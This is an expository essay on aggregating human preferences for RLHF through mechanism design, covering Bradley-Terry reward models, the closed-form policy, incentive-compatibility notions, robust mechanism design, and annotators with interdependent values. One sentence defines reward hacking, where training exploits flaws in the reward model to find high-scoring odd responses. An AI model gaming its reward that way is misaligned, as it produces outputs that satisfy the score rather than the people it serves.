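# Preference aggregation for AI training under misspecified beliefs: which incentive and welfare guarantees hold

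## From people's comparisons to a trained model

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one decision that applies to all of them, as an election does. Training AI models on human judgments is a newer example. Developers ask many people which of a model's outputs they prefer, then use the answers to train a single model that everyone shares. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that the standard training method largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree, and that it has poor guarantees by the standards of social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions.

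When people disagree and know that their answers shape the model, they may also distort those answers to pull it toward their own taste. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which nobody gains by distorting their answers. Many of these rules work in theory because they assume the designer knows facts that a real developer has to estimate, such as what each person values or how many others that person represents.

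### From a choice between two answers to a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes its usual form. Developers start with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a language model they have already trained on a large body of text and then tuned on example answers. The model produces two responses to a prompt $s$, and an annotator (a person whose judgments are used in training) picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people can reliably say which of two paragraphs they prefer, while few can give a paragraph a meaningful score.

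A statistical model then connects choices to tastes. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, each response $y$ has a reward $r(s,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,y) - r(s,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has about a 73 percent chance when the gap is 1 and about 95 percent when it is 3. The formula allows for some noise in people's choices, and for more when the rewards are close.

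The rewards themselves are unknown, so developers fit a neural network $r_\theta$, the reward model, to the recorded choices. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, they minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,y_w) - r_\theta(s,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response would not change it. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is. In pooled training, the usual practice, developers fit one reward model to everyone's choices without recording who made which.

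Finally, developers train the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. They reward it for responses that score well and penalize it for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_\theta(s,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

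The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. Training includes the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd responses that score highly because of some flaw in $r_\theta$, a failure known as reward hacking.

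This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns it into $-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \lambda \log Z(s)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(s,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

and $Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal odds and their rewards differ by 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the better one comes up 73 percent of the time, with $\lambda = 0.5$ about 88 percent, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ almost always. A weak penalty can therefore turn a narrow lead in reward into near certainty, which matters a good deal when the lead reflects a narrow majority. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same solution in reverse: it writes the reward in terms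 of the policy, so that $Z(s)$ cancels and developers can fit the policy straight to the comparisons. As Rawat points out, it inherits the aggregation problem along with the formula.

People no longer supply all of the judgments. In constitutional AI (2022), a short list of written principles replaces human labels for harmlessness. The model uses the principles to criticize and revise its own outputs, and developers train a preference model on the resulting AI-made comparisons. In a 2023 variant, an off-the-shelf language model labels the pairs directly; its developers reported results comparable to those from human labels for summarization and dialogue. In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic published the document it uses in training its general-access Claude models. The document replaces an earlier list of standalone principles and gives reasons for the behavior Anthropic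 wants. Anthropic's account of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, includes the model's criticism of one of the constitution's rules.

The analysis of strategic annotators applies most directly to the part of training that still relies on people's own comparisons. When a model does the labeling, a self-interested annotator has less to manipulate. But somebody chose the principles and the labeling model, and if many people have a say in that choice, the same questions apply to it. Rawat also points out that when a model does the labeling, the preferences no longer trace back to a sample of people, only to that model.

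### Training as a mechanism

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat fine-tuning as a game in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. A provider trains one shared model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city with different specialties. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share a reward model $\mathrm{rm}_i$. The group's size and reward model are its private information, called its type. The provider announces a training rule, which turns all the groups' reports into a model, and a payment rule, which sets each group's charge $p_i$. The groups then report their types, truthfully or not.

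A member's value for the trained model $\pi$ is the average reward of its responses, $v_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathrm{rm}_i(y)$, and the group's utility is $w_i v_i(\pi) - p_i$. Social welfare is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi)$. Sun and colleagues study training rules that maximize this sum minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, such a rule is the ordinary pipeline with $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{rm}_i$ in place of the single reward model, and the same closed-form solution applies. Ordinary RLHF can be described the same way with all payments $p_i$ set to zero, although an annotator in RLHF reports through a series of labels and lies by labeling some pairs falsely.

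Wojtowicz and colleagues justify using a weighted sum with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under this theorem, if society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social preference must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights or a common unit for different people's utilities. Bradley-Terry rewards come in units of choice noise, so an annotator who chooses very consistently looks like one who cares a great deal. Sun and colleagues instead rescale each group's rewards so that they either sum to 1 over all responses or have a maximum of 1. Both conventions are defensible, but every welfare guarantee depends on some such convention, and switching from one of these to the other can change which of two models ranks higher.

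### Honest reports and good outcomes

Take two people, Ana and Ben, and a model that can give either short or long answers. Ana values short answers at 1 and long ones at 0. Ben values long answers at 10 and short ones at 0. With equal weights, long answers give the highest welfare, 10.

Suppose the designer adds up the reported values and trains for the style with the higher total, with no payments. If both people report honestly, the rule picks long answers, which maximizes welfare. But if Ana reports 11 for short answers, the rule picks those instead, raising Ana's utility from 0 to 1 and reducing welfare from 10 to 1. The rule therefore guarantees maximum welfare only when reports are honest, and it gives Ana no reason to report honestly.

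The designer could also toss a coin and give everyone the winner's favorite style. Economists call this a random dictatorship. Neither person can gain by lying, because a report matters only if the person who made it wins the toss, and the winner wants it to be accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when utilities are linear in a fixed set of output features, random dictatorships are strategyproof, meaning that no misreport ever helps. They also prove that such a rule is unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, it delivers the best outcome by those preferences. Yet expected welfare for Ana and Ben is only 5.5, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If Ben valued long answers at 1,000, expected welfare would be about 500 below the maximum. A rule that ignores all reports and always produces short answers is also strategyproof, but it gives even lower welfare.

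An incentive guarantee concerns what people will report, and a welfare guarantee concerns how much the resulting model is worth to them. A designer usually wants both, but proving one is no evidence for the other.

### How strong a promise of honesty

Incentive guarantees come in several strengths, which differ in what an annotator has to assume about everybody else. Write $t_i$ for annotator $i$'s type, $t_{-i}$ for the types of the others, and $u_i(r;t)$ for $i$'s utility when the reports are $r$ and the true types are $t$. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC, the same thing as strategyproof) if for every $i$, every $t$, every misreport $t_i'$ and all possible reports $r_{-i}$ by the others,

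$$u_i(t_i, r_{-i};\, t) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i', r_{-i};\, t).$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which other people's reports determine a menu of possible models for each person, and the mechanism selects that person's favorite. A person's own report can't enlarge the menu, so they gain nothing by misreporting.

Ex post incentive compatibility requires the inequality only when the others are honest, whatever their types turn out to be:

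$$u_i(t_i, t_{-i};\, t) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i', t_{-i};\, t) \quad \text{for all } i,\ t,\ t_i'.$$

Bayesian incentive compatibility weakens this to an average over the others' types, taken with a belief $\mu_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim \mu_i(\cdot\mid t_i)}\big[u_i(t_i, t_{-i};\, t)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim \mu_i(\cdot\mid t_i)}\big[u_i(t_i', t_{-i};\, t)\big] \quad \text{for all } i,\ t_i,\ t_i'.$$

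Each of the three has an approximate version, $\varepsilon$-IC, with $\varepsilon$ subtracted from the right-hand side. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) uses the related term regret for the most an agent could gain by misreporting, so a DSIC mechanism has zero regret and an $\varepsilon$-DSIC one has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ at every profile of reports. Because $\varepsilon$ is in units of utility, whether 0.05 is small depends on how the designer scaled the rewards.

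DSIC implies ex post IC, because honest reports are among the reports that the others might make. Ex post IC implies Bayesian IC under every belief, because an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average. *Robust Mechanism Design*, by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, establishes when the converse is true. Ex post IC does not always imply DSIC, and *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) shows this with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When bids are simultaneous, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. It stops being dominant for the first bidder if the second sees that bid before responding, because the second bidder could adopt a spiteful strategy that punishes only the honest bid. Honest bidding is still best if the second bidder is honest, so the auction remains ex post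 IC. Annotators who can see earlier labels before adding their own are in a similar position to the second bidder.

A more serious problem arises when one person's value depends on what another person knows. Ana's values are private if how much she likes an answer depends only on her own information. Values are interdependent if, say, two doctors compare medical answers and each holds part of the evidence about which answer is correct. Truth-telling cannot then be a dominant strategy. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that in an auction, one bidder's lie may lead the auctioneer to overcharge an honest bidder. The strongest guarantee still possible is ex post IC. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) shows that even simple rules become hard to analyze. A seller with private values simply accepts or refuses a fixed price, but a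 seller with interdependent values has to consider what the buyer's acceptance would reveal about the item. The buyer has to reason the same way about the seller, and an equilibrium may not exist.

### Where estimates enter

Errors about what annotators value arise when developers fit the reward model. Too few comparisons, careless labels or a wrong model of how annotators choose all make $r_\theta$ inaccurate, and the closed-form policy then magnifies the error. Overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its odds against an accurately rated one by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 multiplies the odds by more than seven. If the designer also computes payments from the estimated rewards, the same error affects the incentives.

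Errors about whom the annotators represent affect the result through the weights or, in pooled training, through the mix of people who did the labeling. In the linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, person $n$'s tastes are a vector $\theta_n$ and the social preference is $\sum_n w_n\theta_n$. Using weights $\hat w_n$ instead moves the social preference by $\sum_n(\hat w_n - w_n)\theta_n$, which is serious unless people agree. In the coin-toss example, suppose Ana's and Ben's tastes are equally common among users, but nine in ten annotators share Ana's. Drawing an annotator at random then favors short answers nine times in ten. Nobody gains by lying, so the incentive guarantee still holds, but expected welfare per pair of users falls from 5.5 to 1.9.

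Errors about what annotators believe about one another enter through the payment rule, or only through the argument that honest reporting is in annotators' interest, and need not affect the reward model or the policy objective. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theorists too readily treat one agent's probability assessment of another as common knowledge.

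Suppose the designer trains for short answers whenever Ana's reported value exceeds Ben's, and charges Ana the average loss that the report imposes on Ben. The designer computes this average by assuming that Ben's value for long answers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A report of $r$ then costs Ana $r^2/20$ and wins with probability $r/10$. If Ana shares this belief and Ben is honest, Ana's expected utility is $r/10 - r^2/20$, which is highest at $r = 1$, Ana's true value. But if Ana thinks Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, a report of $r$ seems to win with probability $r/5$. Expected utility becomes $r/5 - r^2/20$, and the best report is 2. Under this belief, exaggerating raises Ana's expected utility from 0.15 to 0.20, so the rule is Bayesian IC only up to an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.05. If Ben's true value is between 1 and 2, the designer then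 trains for short answers even though Ben's value is higher than Ana's.

Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2019), in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*, call Bayesian IC "fragile to errors in the distributions" for this sort of reason. They study auctions of several items, where DSIC rules sometimes capture only a constant fraction of the best possible revenue. They conclude that a seller must settle for approximate Bayesian IC if she wants nearly all of that revenue, faces more than one bidder and knows the bidders' distributions only roughly.

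## Incentive guarantees that do not depend on beliefs

Ana had a reason to exaggerate because the payment rule relied on a wrong guess about her beliefs. The obvious remedy is a rule that uses no such guess. Robert Wilson's criticism of common-knowledge assumptions, now usually called the Wilson doctrine, was an argument for looking for one. *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2021) quotes a passage in which Wilson accepted that the rules of trade are presumably common knowledge, and expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that a useful analysis requires. An AI developer can likewise publish its labeling guidelines and payment formula, but it has no practical way to find out what thousands of annotators think about one another.

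Dropping the guess requires a way to describe all the beliefs people might hold. Ana's belief about Ben's taste matters, but so does her belief about what Ben believes, because his report may depend on it, and these beliefs about beliefs continue indefinitely. In 1967 John Harsanyi proposed describing them compactly by giving each person $i$ a type $s_i$. The type fixes both a payoff type $\hat\theta_i(s_i)$, meaning the person's tastes or information, and a belief $\hat\pi_i(s_i)$, which is a probability distribution over the other people's types. Since those types include beliefs too, one distribution captures the whole hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. A type space is a list of everyone's possible types, with the payoff type and belief for each.

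The rule that charged Ana $r^2/20$ relied on a very small type space, in which each possible taste came with exactly one belief about Ben and the designer knew which. A larger type space can contain several types of Ana who all value short answers at 1 but hold different beliefs about Ben.

### One rule for every belief

In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris ask which rules a designer can implement on every type space, meaning that honest reporting is an equilibrium on each one. They let a designer who knows the belief structure tailor the payments to it. They prove that, in a large class of settings, a rule is implementable on every type space if and only if a single set of payments makes it ex post IC, so tailoring the payments does not help.

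The class consists of separable environments, in which an outcome has a common part, such as the trained model, and a private part for each person, such as a payment. Each person cares only about the common part and their own private part. The designer wants exactly one common part for each combination of payoff types, and the payments available to one person do not depend on what the others pay. Fine-tuning usually fits this description. The training objective with a Kullback-Leibler penalty has exactly one solution, so the reports determine the model, and a provider can set each group's charge separately. Ordinary RLHF also fits, with every payment fixed at zero.

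Half of the proof is the earlier averaging argument, which shows that an ex post IC rule is Bayesian IC under every belief. The designer can therefore use the rule unchanged on any type space.

The other half uses point beliefs. Fix one combination $\theta_{-i}$ of the others' payoff types, and consider the type space in which the others can have no other types and person $i$ is certain of this. An average over a single case is just that case, so Bayesian IC on this type space is the inequality

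$$\tilde u_i\big(f_0(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\, g_i(\theta_i),\, \theta\big) \;\ge\; \tilde u_i\big(f_0(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\, g_i(\theta_i'),\, \theta\big) \quad \text{for all } \theta_i,\ \theta_i',$$

where $f_0$ is the training rule and $g_i$ the payment. By assumption the rule is implementable on this type space, so some $g_i$ satisfies the inequality. Repeating the step for every $\theta_{-i}$ and every person gives a large collection of payment functions. The designer then assembles them into one rule: when the reports are $\theta$, person $i$ faces the payment function found for $\theta_{-i}$. The assembled rule satisfies the ex post inequality everywhere.

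With private values, ex post IC and DSIC coincide. In RLHF without payments, a training rule must therefore be strategyproof if honesty is to be in annotators' interest whatever they believe about one another. This severely limits the designer's options, leaving rules like the random dictatorship, which gave Ana and Ben an expected welfare of 5.5 out of a possible 10.

The theorem can fail at the assembly step. Suppose the departments of a company compensate one another for the model they share, and the provider keeps nothing, so payments must sum to zero. One department's payment then limits another's, and payments taken from different type spaces need not sum to zero when the designer combines them. Bergemann and Morris show that under this budget constraint the equivalence fails in some cases, where every type space has a balanced rule that works but no balanced rule is ex post IC.

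It can also fail when the designer would accept more than one outcome. Brooks and Du give an example from Bergemann and Morris with three outcomes and no payments. Ana is either flexible or firm, and Ben is either an expert or a novice. The designer accepts model $a$ or model $b$ if Ana is flexible and wants model $c$ if she is firm. When Ben is an expert, flexible Ana gains 1 from $a$ and loses 1 from $b$. When he is a novice, the signs are reversed. She gets 0 from $c$ in both cases. Firm Ana gets 1 from $c$ and 0 from the others. Letting Ana choose the model works under every belief, because whichever of $a$ and $b$ she expects to be better never has a negative expected value. An ex post IC rule that picks a model without randomizing would have to choose $a$ when Ben is an expert and $b$ when he is a novice, or flexible Ana would claim to be firm. But when Ana is flexible, Ben gets 2 from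 the model that is bad for her and 0 from the one that is good for her, so he would misreport.

### Bets on other people's answers

A designer who knows people's beliefs can exploit those beliefs. In papers from 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that when buyers' beliefs vary with their tastes, a seller can use bets to make buyers reveal their tastes and can still keep all the gains from trade.

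Suppose short answers are worth either 1 or 3 to Ana, and a provider wants to charge her the full amount. If the price were simply whatever value she reports, a high-value Ana would report 1 and save 2. But suppose a low-value Ana thinks Ben prefers long answers with probability 0.6, while a high-value Ana, who expects others to share her taste, puts the probability at 0.4. The provider attaches a bet to the low report. Ana receives 4 if Ben turns out to prefer long answers and pays 6 if he does not. At belief $p$ the bet is worth

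$$4p - 6(1-p) = 10p - 6,$$

which is 0 for the low-value Ana and $-2$ for the high-value Ana. A high-value Ana who lies saves 2 on the price and expects to lose 2 on the bet, so she has nothing to gain by lying. The provider collects the full value from both.

Each error of 0.05 in the assumed belief changes the value of the bet by 0.5. A low-value Ana whose belief is really 0.55 expects to lose 0.5 and would rather not take part. A high-value Ana whose belief is really 0.45 gains 0.5 by lying. If the high-value Ana's belief is 0.65, the bet is worth $+0.5$ to her and she gains 2.5 by lying. The problem gets worse when people with different tastes hold similar beliefs, because the stakes have to rise. If the high-value Ana believed 0.59, the provider would need a bet of $+80$ against $-120$ to deter her. An error of 0.05 would then change the bet's value by 10, more than three times the most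 that the short answers could be worth to her.

The construction also relies on a property that Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004, which economists call "beliefs determine preferences". If the provider knows what Ana believes about Ben, it can work out what she likes. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, call this property counterintuitive and explain that it went unnoticed because almost any common prior on a fixed type space implies it. But it fails if the type space includes a high-value Ana whose belief is also 0.6. The bet is fair for her too, so she gains the full 2 by lying. Peer prediction, which pays annotators by comparing their answers, also uses bets of this general kind.

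### When a small margin of error is enough

A designer might reasonably object that this sets up a false choice between trusting one estimate of beliefs and guarding against every belief imaginable. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, study what lies between. They give each type $t$ a set of beliefs $\Pi(t)$ and require honesty to be best on average under every belief in the set. Their main example is $\varepsilon$-contamination,

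$$\Pi_\varepsilon(t) = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(t) + \varepsilon\,\pi' : \pi' \text{ any distribution}\},$$

in which the designer's estimate $\pi(t)$ is right except for a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, which could be anywhere. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the requirement is Bayesian IC, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is ex post IC. It would be natural to expect that a very small $\varepsilon$ leaves most Bayesian rules standing. In many settings it does not.

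The payment of $r^2/20$ shows why. Suppose Ana values short answers at 1. She starts from the belief the designer assumed, that Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, but moves 1 percent of the probability onto the single value 1.1. Honest reporting now gives her an expected utility of 0.049, while a report slightly above 1.1 gives about 0.058. However little probability she moves, moving it to some value just above her own makes exaggeration worthwhile.

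Lopomo and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $t$ be a single number, let $q(t,s)$ be how much the rule gives a person who reports $t$ when the state is $s$ (here, the others' types), and let $p(t,s)$ be the payment. The theorem requires "fully overlapping" beliefs: people with nearly equal $t$ must share a set of beliefs so rich that only the zero function has an average of zero under all of them. Contamination by any $\varepsilon > 0$ satisfies this as long as the designer's estimate changes smoothly with $t$. Payments must then satisfy

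$$p(t,s) - p(0,s) = t\,q(t,s) - \int_0^t q(x,s)\,dx \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

For a single shared belief, a standard argument shows that the two sides are equal on average. If this holds for every shared belief, the two sides must be equal in each state. That rules out bets whose terms depend on the report, because two payment schedules for the same $q$ can differ only by an amount that depends on $s$ alone. If reporting a higher $t$ also never reduces $q$ in any state, the mechanism is ex post IC.

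In Ana's case, $q$ is 1 when her report exceeds Ben's value $b$ and 0 otherwise. Under the formula, she pays $b$ whenever short answers win, plus or minus an amount that her report cannot affect. This is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges people for the loss they impose on others. Its average over the designer's assumed distribution is $r^2/20$, so a designer whose estimate is right collects the same amount on average under either schedule.

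The theorem concerns exact guarantees. In the 1 percent example, the gain from lying is less than 0.01, and a designer who tolerates gains of that size can keep the averaged payment. Bets can also deter lying despite small errors in beliefs when there are only a few types with very different beliefs. If the provider doubles the bet to $+8$ against $-12$, a high-value Ana with a belief of 0.4 loses 2 overall by lying, and she still loses 1 if her belief is really 0.45. The provider would have to offer the low-value Ana a discount, since she now stands to lose more if her own belief is wrong. Lopomo and colleagues construct a similar case with a continuum of types, in which people with values below one half hold a clearly separate set of beliefs from people with values above it. Exact guarantees from bets therefore depend on whether two people with almost the same tastes could hold the same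 beliefs about everyone else. It seems hard to deny that annotators could, so a designer who wants exact honesty with any margin for error will usually end up with ex post IC.

### What it costs to ignore beliefs

Bergemann and Morris hold the training rule fixed and ask what implementing it requires. A designer who cares only about some total, such as revenue, might accept different outcomes under different beliefs, and might do better by asking people what they believe. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, examine this possibility for a seller who has a prior $f$ over bidders' values, knows nothing about their beliefs, and judges an auction by its revenue under the worst belief structure. They prove that if $f$ is regular, no auction guarantees more revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction.

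Regularity is a condition on virtual values. With values on a grid of step $h$, bidder $i$'s virtual value is

$$\varphi_i(v) = v_i - h\,\frac{\sum_{v_i' > v_i} f(v_i', v_{-i})}{f(v_i, v_{-i})}.$$

The virtual value $\varphi_i$ measures the revenue from selling to a bidder with value $v_i$, minus the price cut that the seller must then allow that bidder at higher values. The prior is regular if $\varphi_i$ never falls as $v_i$ rises, whatever the other bidders' values.

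To prove the result, Chung and Ely find beliefs that make asking about beliefs useless. A bidder with value $v_i$ believes about the others what someone would believe who knew only that the bidder's value was at least $v_i$:

$$\pi_i^*(v_{-i} \mid v_i) \;\propto \sum_{v_i' \ge v_i} f(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

Brooks and Du trace these beliefs to the linear program that maximizes revenue over dominant-strategy auctions. Under regularity, the binding incentive constraints are those that stop a bidder from reporting a value one step too low, with one constraint for each combination of the others' values. Replacing a group of binding constraints with a suitably weighted sum of them leaves the program's optimal value unchanged. The right weights, scaled to add up to one, are $\pi_i^*$, so the summed constraint becomes a Bayesian IC constraint under those beliefs. When bidders hold these beliefs, the best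 Bayesian auction therefore earns no more than the best dominant-strategy auction.

Brooks and Du call the result beautiful but list its limits. It requires private values and regularity. The worst-case beliefs generally do not come from any common prior, and Chung and Ely's examples show that the result can fail if the seller may assume a common prior. Tilman Börgers objected in 2013 that other mechanisms do equally well in the worst case and better in other cases, an argument that *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019) develops with side bets. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends Chung and Ely's argument beyond single-item auctions to general choices with private values and payments, under a further condition on which incentive constraints bind. Chung and Ely's seller still uses $f$ to set reserve prices, so an error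 in $f$ reduces revenue even though every bidder remains honest.

Developers seldom want revenue from annotators. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) covers the more general case where the designer may have other goals, such as welfare. The designer has a prior over some of what people know, such as their tastes, and only a list of possibilities for the rest, such as their beliefs. The outcome of a knowledge-based mechanism depends only on the part covered by the prior. Zhang and Zhou show that the best knowledge-based mechanism has the best worst-case performance of any mechanism under two conditions. People who differ only in the part the prior doesn't cover must all be most tempted by the same lie, and they must be varied enough that a single worst-case type can represent them all.

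One of Zhang and Zhou's applications is a vote between two alternatives without payments, which is close to a choice between two candidate models. Under a regularity condition, a planner who cares about welfare and knows nothing about voters' beliefs can do no better in the worst case than use a dominant-strategy rule, here a generalized form of majority voting. Zhang and Zhou also prove a partial converse. When people with the same tastes would want to misreport in different ways, the designer can sometimes gain by asking about more than their tastes.

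### Annotators as witnesses

All of these results are easiest to apply when values are private, and whether they are depends partly on what the developer asks annotators for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear which role they want annotators to play. Sometimes annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the designers can overrule them. Sometimes they provide evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true or harmful. Sometimes they have authority, meaning that their preferences count because they represent the people the model will affect.

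When annotations serve as evidence about a fact, a developer should choose annotators for their expertise and can treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. When annotators instead have the authority to decide, the developer needs a random or otherwise representative sample, and disagreement is not a defect, since people are entitled to want different things. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each according to its purpose. Experts might judge a response's accuracy, for example, while a representative panel judges its tone.

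The assumption of private values fits the authority reading. Values are interdependent when annotators supply evidence about a fact they themselves care about, as with the two doctors who each held part of the evidence. But an annotator who wants the model to recommend a favorite drug regardless of the facts has private values, even if the developer treats their answers as evidence.

Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, work through a public-good example that carries over to this case. Let $x$ be the level of some shared feature of the model, such as how strongly it warns about a drug. Each of $I$ annotators has a signal $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 and values each unit of the feature at $\theta_i + \gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j$, so $\gamma$ measures how much the others' evidence matters. Providing $x$ costs $x^2/2$. Welfare is highest at $x = (1+\gamma(I-1))\sum_i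 \theta_i$. The designer sets $x$ by this formula from the reports and charges annotator $i$

$$(1+\gamma(I-1))\Big(\gamma\,\theta_i \sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j + \tfrac12\theta_i^2\Big),$$

also computed from the reports. If the others' true signals are $\theta_j$ and they report $\theta_j'$, annotator $i$'s best report is

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \gamma\sum_{j\neq i}(\theta_j - \theta_j').$$

When the others are honest, the sum is zero and honesty is best, whatever their signals are, so the rule is ex post IC for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if $\gamma = 0$. With interdependent values, someone else's lie hides information that Ana cares about. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and she knows that Ben has understated his signal by 0.4, her best response is to overstate hers by 0.2, because an honest report would leave the model further from what the evidence supports.

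Ex post IC therefore ensures that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only reasonable way to behave. Bergemann and Morris ask when people must report honestly if they know nothing about each other except that everyone is rational. In this example, $k$ rounds of eliminating reports that are never a best response leave each person's report within $(\gamma(I-1))^k$ of the truth. With three annotators and $\gamma = 0.4$, reports must be within about 0.11 of the truth after ten rounds and within 0.012 after twenty. Reports converge on the truth if $\gamma < 1/(I-1)$. With 101 annotators, $\gamma$ must be below 0.01, so a large panel can meet the condition only if each person cares very little about each other person's evidence.

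Above the limit no mechanism will do, however elaborate. Suppose each annotator is certain that every other annotator has the signal

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\gamma(I-1)}\Big(\frac12 - \theta_i\Big).$$

Someone with a high signal then thinks the others' signals are low, and someone with a low signal thinks they are high. These beliefs exactly offset the difference in signals, so everyone values the feature at $\tfrac12(1+\gamma(I-1))$. People with different evidence therefore want the same thing, and their behavior need not reveal which evidence they hold.

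Bergemann and Morris also show how $\gamma$ can arise from the statistics of evidence. Two annotators each care about a shared fact, with variance $\sigma_0^2$, plus a personal component, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and each sees the sum of the two with noise of variance $\tau_i^2$. Bayes' rule then gives the weight on the other person's signal, relative to one's own, as

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\tau_i^2}{\sigma_0^2\tau_j^2 + \sigma_0^2\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_0^2\sigma_j^2 + \tau_j^2\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

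If all the variances equal 1, the weight is 0.2, well below the limit of 1 for two people. If the personal components vanish, so that both annotators care only about the fact, the weights become $\tau_1^2/\tau_2^2$ and $\tau_2^2/\tau_1^2$. For two people with unequal weights, the condition is that the product of the weights be less than 1. Here the product is 1 whatever the noise, so the condition fails in what looks like the most favorable case. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, as it is whenever people's interests coincide, but each annotator may have reason to distort their report if they expect the other to do so.

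Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, finds the same gap in a setting without payments. An organization wants to give a resource to its most deserving member, and everyone benefits if a deserving person gets it. Each member knows their own merit and that of their network neighbors. An ex post IC rule can pick the most deserving member when reports are honest if and only if nobody is isolated in the network. Picking that member in every equilibrium, under all beliefs, requires at least two members who are connected to everyone else.

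### Evidence of more than one kind

In these examples a single number sums up each person's information, but real evidence usually has several dimensions. A doctor comparing two medical answers, for example, may have separate information about a drug's safety and its effectiveness. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, show that with several dimensions of information, interdependent values and unrestricted payments, the only deterministic rules that are generically ex post implementable are constant ones, which choose the same alternative whatever anyone reports. "Generically" means that exceptions exist but depend on special coincidences in how people value the alternatives.

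A rule that chooses between two models switches its choice at some boundary in the space of possible signals. If Ana strictly preferred one model at a point on the boundary, after payments, she could get it by slightly changing her report, so she must be indifferent all along the boundary. The boundary must therefore follow the rate at which she trades off her evidence on safety against her evidence on effectiveness. Ben also cares about Ana's evidence and must be indifferent along the same boundary, but he may trade off the two kinds of evidence at a different rate. Payments leave some room for adjustment, but Jehiel and colleagues prove that certain of these rates must be the same for all agents. This requirement is a system of differential equations that typical valuation functions do not satisfy. The difficulty does not arise with one-dimensional signals, because there is nothing to trade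 off.

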